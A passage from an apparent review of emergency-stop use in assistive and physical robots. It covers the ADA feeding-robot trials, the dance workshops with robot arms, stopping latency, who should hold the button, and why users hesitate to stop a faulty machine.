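We can learn little about stopping from the 90% figure, because it measures how often participants finished the task, which didn't require them to interrupt a movement. Users say "think again" to request a different movement, often after the wrong one has ended. Ho and colleagues mention that participants said "EMS stop" when they noticed errors, but they don't report how often or how quickly. They also don't report whether anyone cancelled a movement by resisting it, so the study didn't measure how reliably either method works.

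The conditions were also easier than real use. A hidden experimenter listened to the spoken commands and pressed the matching keys, so no speech recogniser could miss them. The researchers had prepared the stimulation in advance, so nobody had to wait for the system to plan a movement. None of the tasks was urgent, and a wrong movement usually led to nothing worse than a wasted attempt.

The researchers had also asked people to let the stimulation guide them and to describe their thoughts aloud, which probably encouraged them to let wrong movements finish. Refusing a movement was harder than in real use because the researchers had turned off the spoken preview, so people couldn't hear that the system was about to turn their neck.

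### Six meals with a feeding robot

Nobody planned the faults in the trials of ADA, a feeding robot from the University of Washington. Nanavati and colleagues first had six people with motor impairments use it to eat a meal in a campus cafeteria, office or conference room. The arm could stop in four ways:

- The user could pause it in a web app on their own phone or tablet.
- The user could press an emergency stop, which was an ordinary accessibility button plugged into the robot's laptop and mounted within their reach.
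- The arm stopped if the force on the fork passed a limit, which was 1 newton when approaching the face and higher when picking up food.
- A watchdog program checked 60 times a second that the button and force sensor were connected and that nobody had pressed the button. The arm stopped if it went half a second without an all-clear.

A researcher also monitored the software during each meal and could shut it down.

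The six people ate 137 bites between them. They solved 47 problems themselves, and researchers stepped in 24 times. Most of the problems were mundane, such as a dropped strawberry, a lost wireless connection or a fork that had slipped in the robot's grip.

The published log describes three uses of the emergency stop. During one man's meal, the arm made an extremely large movement on its way back to the plate. A researcher pressed the button, but the press didn't register, and a second researcher had to shut down the arm's controllers.

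Jonathan Ko, the man with quadriplegia who later tried the robot at home, ate next. When the arm made a similar movement during his meal, he pressed the button himself and the arm stopped immediately. The researchers replaced the button's worn adapter only after his meal, so he was probably relying on the part that had failed a day or so earlier. The watchdog should stop the arm if the button comes unplugged, but it apparently didn't detect that the adapter was missing presses while still connected.

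Another participant made the third press by mistake, and researchers had to restart the code. An accidental press also interrupted the PR2 feeding robot that Park and colleagues tested.

Two deliberate presses, one of which worked, are far too few to estimate a failure rate. The log is still valuable because it includes the failed press and an accidental one. It mentions no injury in any of the three cases, so a reporting system that covered only injuries would have missed them all.

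Ko's press is also a rare recorded case of a disabled user stopping a robot because of a real fault while it was feeding him. In the comparison trials by Rafiq and colleagues, users also stopped a dressing robot when a snagged sleeve pulled too hard, but the researchers had staged those snags.

The pause appears three times in ADA's log of problems. One man used it after sending the fork towards his mouth with no food on it, and two other people used it when the software stalled. All three could continue their meals afterwards, whereas researchers restarted the software after both emergency presses that worked.

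### A pause that isn't always available

Some people couldn't use the pause while they were eating. One participant controlled his phone by voice, so he couldn't give it commands while he was chewing or other people were talking. Ko operated a mouth joystick by sucking on a straw, which could make him choke if he had food in his mouth. Both of them therefore needed the separate button.

The app also failed when one man's browser kept opening full-screen pop-ups that covered the controls. This happened twice while the arm was moving, and both times the app cancelled the movement because it was no longer on the screen. Cancelling was a good response because the user couldn't reach the pause button behind the pop-up.

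Another fault made the robot come back after the user had sent it away. The man with voice control pressed "back" by mistake when he meant to retry a movement. The arm withdrew from his mouth, but he had switched on a setting that let it continue automatically whenever it detected a face, so it approached him again. The designers fixed this before the next participant's meal. The arm's return would have been much more alarming to someone who had sent it away because it was hurting them.

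Two people also forgot about the robot during conversation, even though this was their first meal with it. One left the fork a few centimetres from his face for about two minutes, and the other left it at her mouth for about one. Neither was in danger, because the arm was waiting for an instruction.

### Five days at home

Ko then used the robot for ten meals at home. Nanavati and colleagues describe him pausing it to steer the fork by hand, but they don't report how many times he paused it or whether he pressed the emergency stop again.

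The stop button also took up space that the feeding robot needed, because both have to be close to the user. Together with his laptop, phone and mouth joystick, the button left so little room that Ko compared some of the arm's movements to "threading a needle".

Ko also avoided some situations in which he might have needed to stop the arm. In poor lighting, the robot sometimes detected his face in the wrong place, and he didn't want it coming near his eyes, so he steered the last part of the approach himself. At first this took many commands, so he changed the arm's waiting position until turning a single joint brought the fork to his mouth. He could then control the whole approach with one on-screen button.

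A count of emergency stops would miss this kind of caution. A user who never presses stop might be failing to notice faults, but might also have learned which movements to avoid. Users who hadn't helped design the system might not find a solution like Ko's.

### When someone else holds the button

*Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes five three-day workshops in which professional dancers improvised in close contact with robots. In the later workshops, one dancer steered a robot arm by hand while a second arm copied its movements beside another dancer. Two other people watched, each holding the emergency stop for one arm. The paper describes three episodes that the team chose from 60 video clips as illustrations, so they can't show how often such episodes happen.

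In one episode, the dancer steering the arm had her eyes closed. The other dancer was crouching under the second arm when it swung down and lightly touched their back. The person with the stop button was visibly distressed and had a hand over it, but didn't press it. She later said she thought the dancer was taking risks on purpose, and had asked herself "should I make the decision to shut it down?" The dancer who was touched said it had been one of their nicest moments with the robot.

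The other episode began when somebody played a recorded movement on the wrong arm. The dancer beside it was leaning back on cushions, had taken off their prostheses and wasn't expecting to perform. The video shows how the people in the room reacted:

| Time in the video | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 seconds | The button holder began following the tip of the arm, and the software operator looked up from his screen |
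| 20 seconds | The dancer drew in their arms and glanced at the button holder, and the software operator made a worried noise and stood up |
| 27 seconds | The arm changed direction and moved quickly towards the dancer's legs |
| 29 seconds | The arm came close to the dancer's thigh, and the button holder pressed stop |

The power went off, and the arm froze before it hit anyone. By then, about nine seconds had passed since people first showed clear signs of concern, and nobody had said "stop". Even after the arm turned towards the dancer, the button holder took about two seconds to press the button, although she was watching closely with her hand already over it. People in laboratory reaction-time tests were much faster, but they knew which movements counted as faults, whereas she had to decide whether this was one.

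The person holding the stop button apologised after pressing it. She said she had worried about spoiling a dancer's fun by shutting the robot down, and afterwards she wasn't sure she had pressed the button properly. Someone else observed that the people involved would "all necessarily have different stopping points". The team discussed whether the button should be held by a robotics expert, who would understand the arm better, or a dance expert, who would understand the dancer better.

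### What another person adds

A helper can stop the machine when the user can't. The user may have fainted or be unable to move, or the machine may be controlling their hand. A helper can also see an arm approaching the user from behind. In the feeding trial, when one researcher's button failed, another was there to shut down the software.

But a helper can't feel what the user feels. A washcloth rubbing a sore patch looks much the same as one rubbing healthy skin, so the user has to tell the helper that something is wrong, and this takes time. Using the earlier estimates for an arm moving at 10 centimetres per second, a user with a nearby button stops it in 0.65 seconds. Suppose the user has to say "stop" to a helper, who then takes 0.3 seconds to react before pressing:

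0.40 (noticing) + 0.40 (speaking) + 0.30 (helper reacting) + 0.15 (pressing) + 0.10 (halting) = 1.35 seconds

The arm would travel about 13.5 centimetres instead of 6.5. A helper who sees the fault when the user does could avoid this delay, but only if the fault is visible.

Giving both people a stop button can reduce misses. If each would fail to stop 10% of dangerous movements, and their failures were independent, both would fail only 1% of the time. But if each also wrongly stopped 5% of harmless movements, the pair would interrupt nearly 10% of them. Their failures also may not be independent. The dancer on the cushions glanced at the button holder and didn't speak, perhaps leaving the decision to her. If two people each expect the other to act, they could miss more dangerous movements than one person who knows that nobody else will act.

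Giving the only button to somebody else also takes control away from the user. Benford and colleagues did not want to be overprotective of dancers with disabilities, whom they regarded as skilled professionals. If the button holder had stopped the arm when it touched the dancer's back, this would have ended something the dancer was enjoying. For someone who already depends on carers, a robot that only a carer can stop offers less independence than it seems to.

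### Users who want their own stop

Some users have asked for a stop they control. *Interactive Assistive Robots for Persons with Impairments*, a set of slides by Kyrarini (2023), describes a robot that holds a cup to a person's lips. The user presses on the front of the cup to raise it and on the back to lower it. The robot also has a safety limit of 2.5 newtons, about the weight of 250 grams. Twenty-five people, including one with tetraplegia, tested how it served the cup. The slides still list a "user-controlled emergency stop" among the things users wanted.

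The request makes sense because the force limit responds only to pressure. It can't detect that someone sees the cup coming at a bad angle or needs to cough.

Users also need a way to stop a robot that is working perfectly. Tyler Schrenk, who was paralysed by a spinal cord injury and helped design ADA, worked with the researchers to list things that could go wrong during a meal. Several had nothing to do with a faulty robot. For example, the user might start coughing, get drawn into a conversation or no longer want the bite. Schrenk pointed out that users could deal with many of the problems themselves if they had enough control.

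People also differ in where they want the button. In a study of six non-disabled people, *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (2021), each participant could choose to hold the emergency stop or have it on a table beside them. Someone holding the button can press it sooner, but keeping it on the table leaves both hands free and probably reduces accidental presses.

### Why people might not stop the machine

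Uncertainty about which movements are normal has the most direct support. Some people in the stimulation study read meaning into meaningless movements, and the button holder in the dance workshop couldn't tell whether a risk was deliberate. These are observations of what people did and said. To measure how this uncertainty affects stopping, researchers would have to compare people who know the machine's normal movements with people who don't.

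Trust could plausibly make people slower to press the stop button, but the evidence for this is less direct. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) describes an experiment in which robots made deliberate mistakes while feeding and washing younger and older adults. It examines how the mistakes affected trust, not whether trust delayed people from stopping the robot. General confidence in a robot doesn't always prevent someone from stopping it. Ko pressed the emergency stop during his first meal and still agreed afterwards that he had felt confident he would remain safe.

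People may also cooperate with a faulty machine out of politeness. In *Help, Anyone?* (2016), a malfunctioning robot asked its users for help, and all 38 were willing. One pair ignored several requests and called the experimenter, who told them to follow the robot's instructions. They then helped every time. The result shows that people will help a faulty robot when it asks, particularly if the person in charge approves, but not that they would put up with a robot hurting them.

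Consideration for other people may matter more than politeness towards a robot. The button holder worried about spoiling the dancer's enjoyment. Ko said that if the researchers hadn't been there, he could have taken a bite, worked for half an hour and taken another without feeling guilty about keeping anyone waiting. Someone who feels that way might also hesitate to press a stop that makes a carer come and restart the robot. This is a guess, but it fits signal detection theory, which predicts that people respond less readily when false alarms have worse consequences.

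In the assembly experiments described earlier, some people tapped a robot too gently because they were afraid of breaking it. A similar fear could weaken a push meant to stop an arm. It seems less likely to keep people from pressing a button designed to stop the machine, although the dancers' robot stopped with a loud clunk that might put off a nervous user.

Lack of practice could make people hesitate or press the stop button incorrectly. The button holder wasn't sure she had pressed it properly, which suggests that she needed practice. Benford and colleagues recommend practical training with the robot as well as safety briefings. They also suggest letting people feel a robot hit them, within safe limits, because the dancers found it hard to imagine the consequences of a collision. This advice is sensible, but it comes from the team's reflections on workshops that didn't compare people who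 had practised with people who hadn't.

The presence of researchers may affect whether people stop a machine, because participants can reasonably assume that somebody will step in before they get hurt. A user alone at home might press stop sooner because nobody else can, or later because nobody has told them to expect a fault. Researchers could test this by letting people use a robot normally for several weeks, then introducing one harmless wrong movement without saying when it will come.
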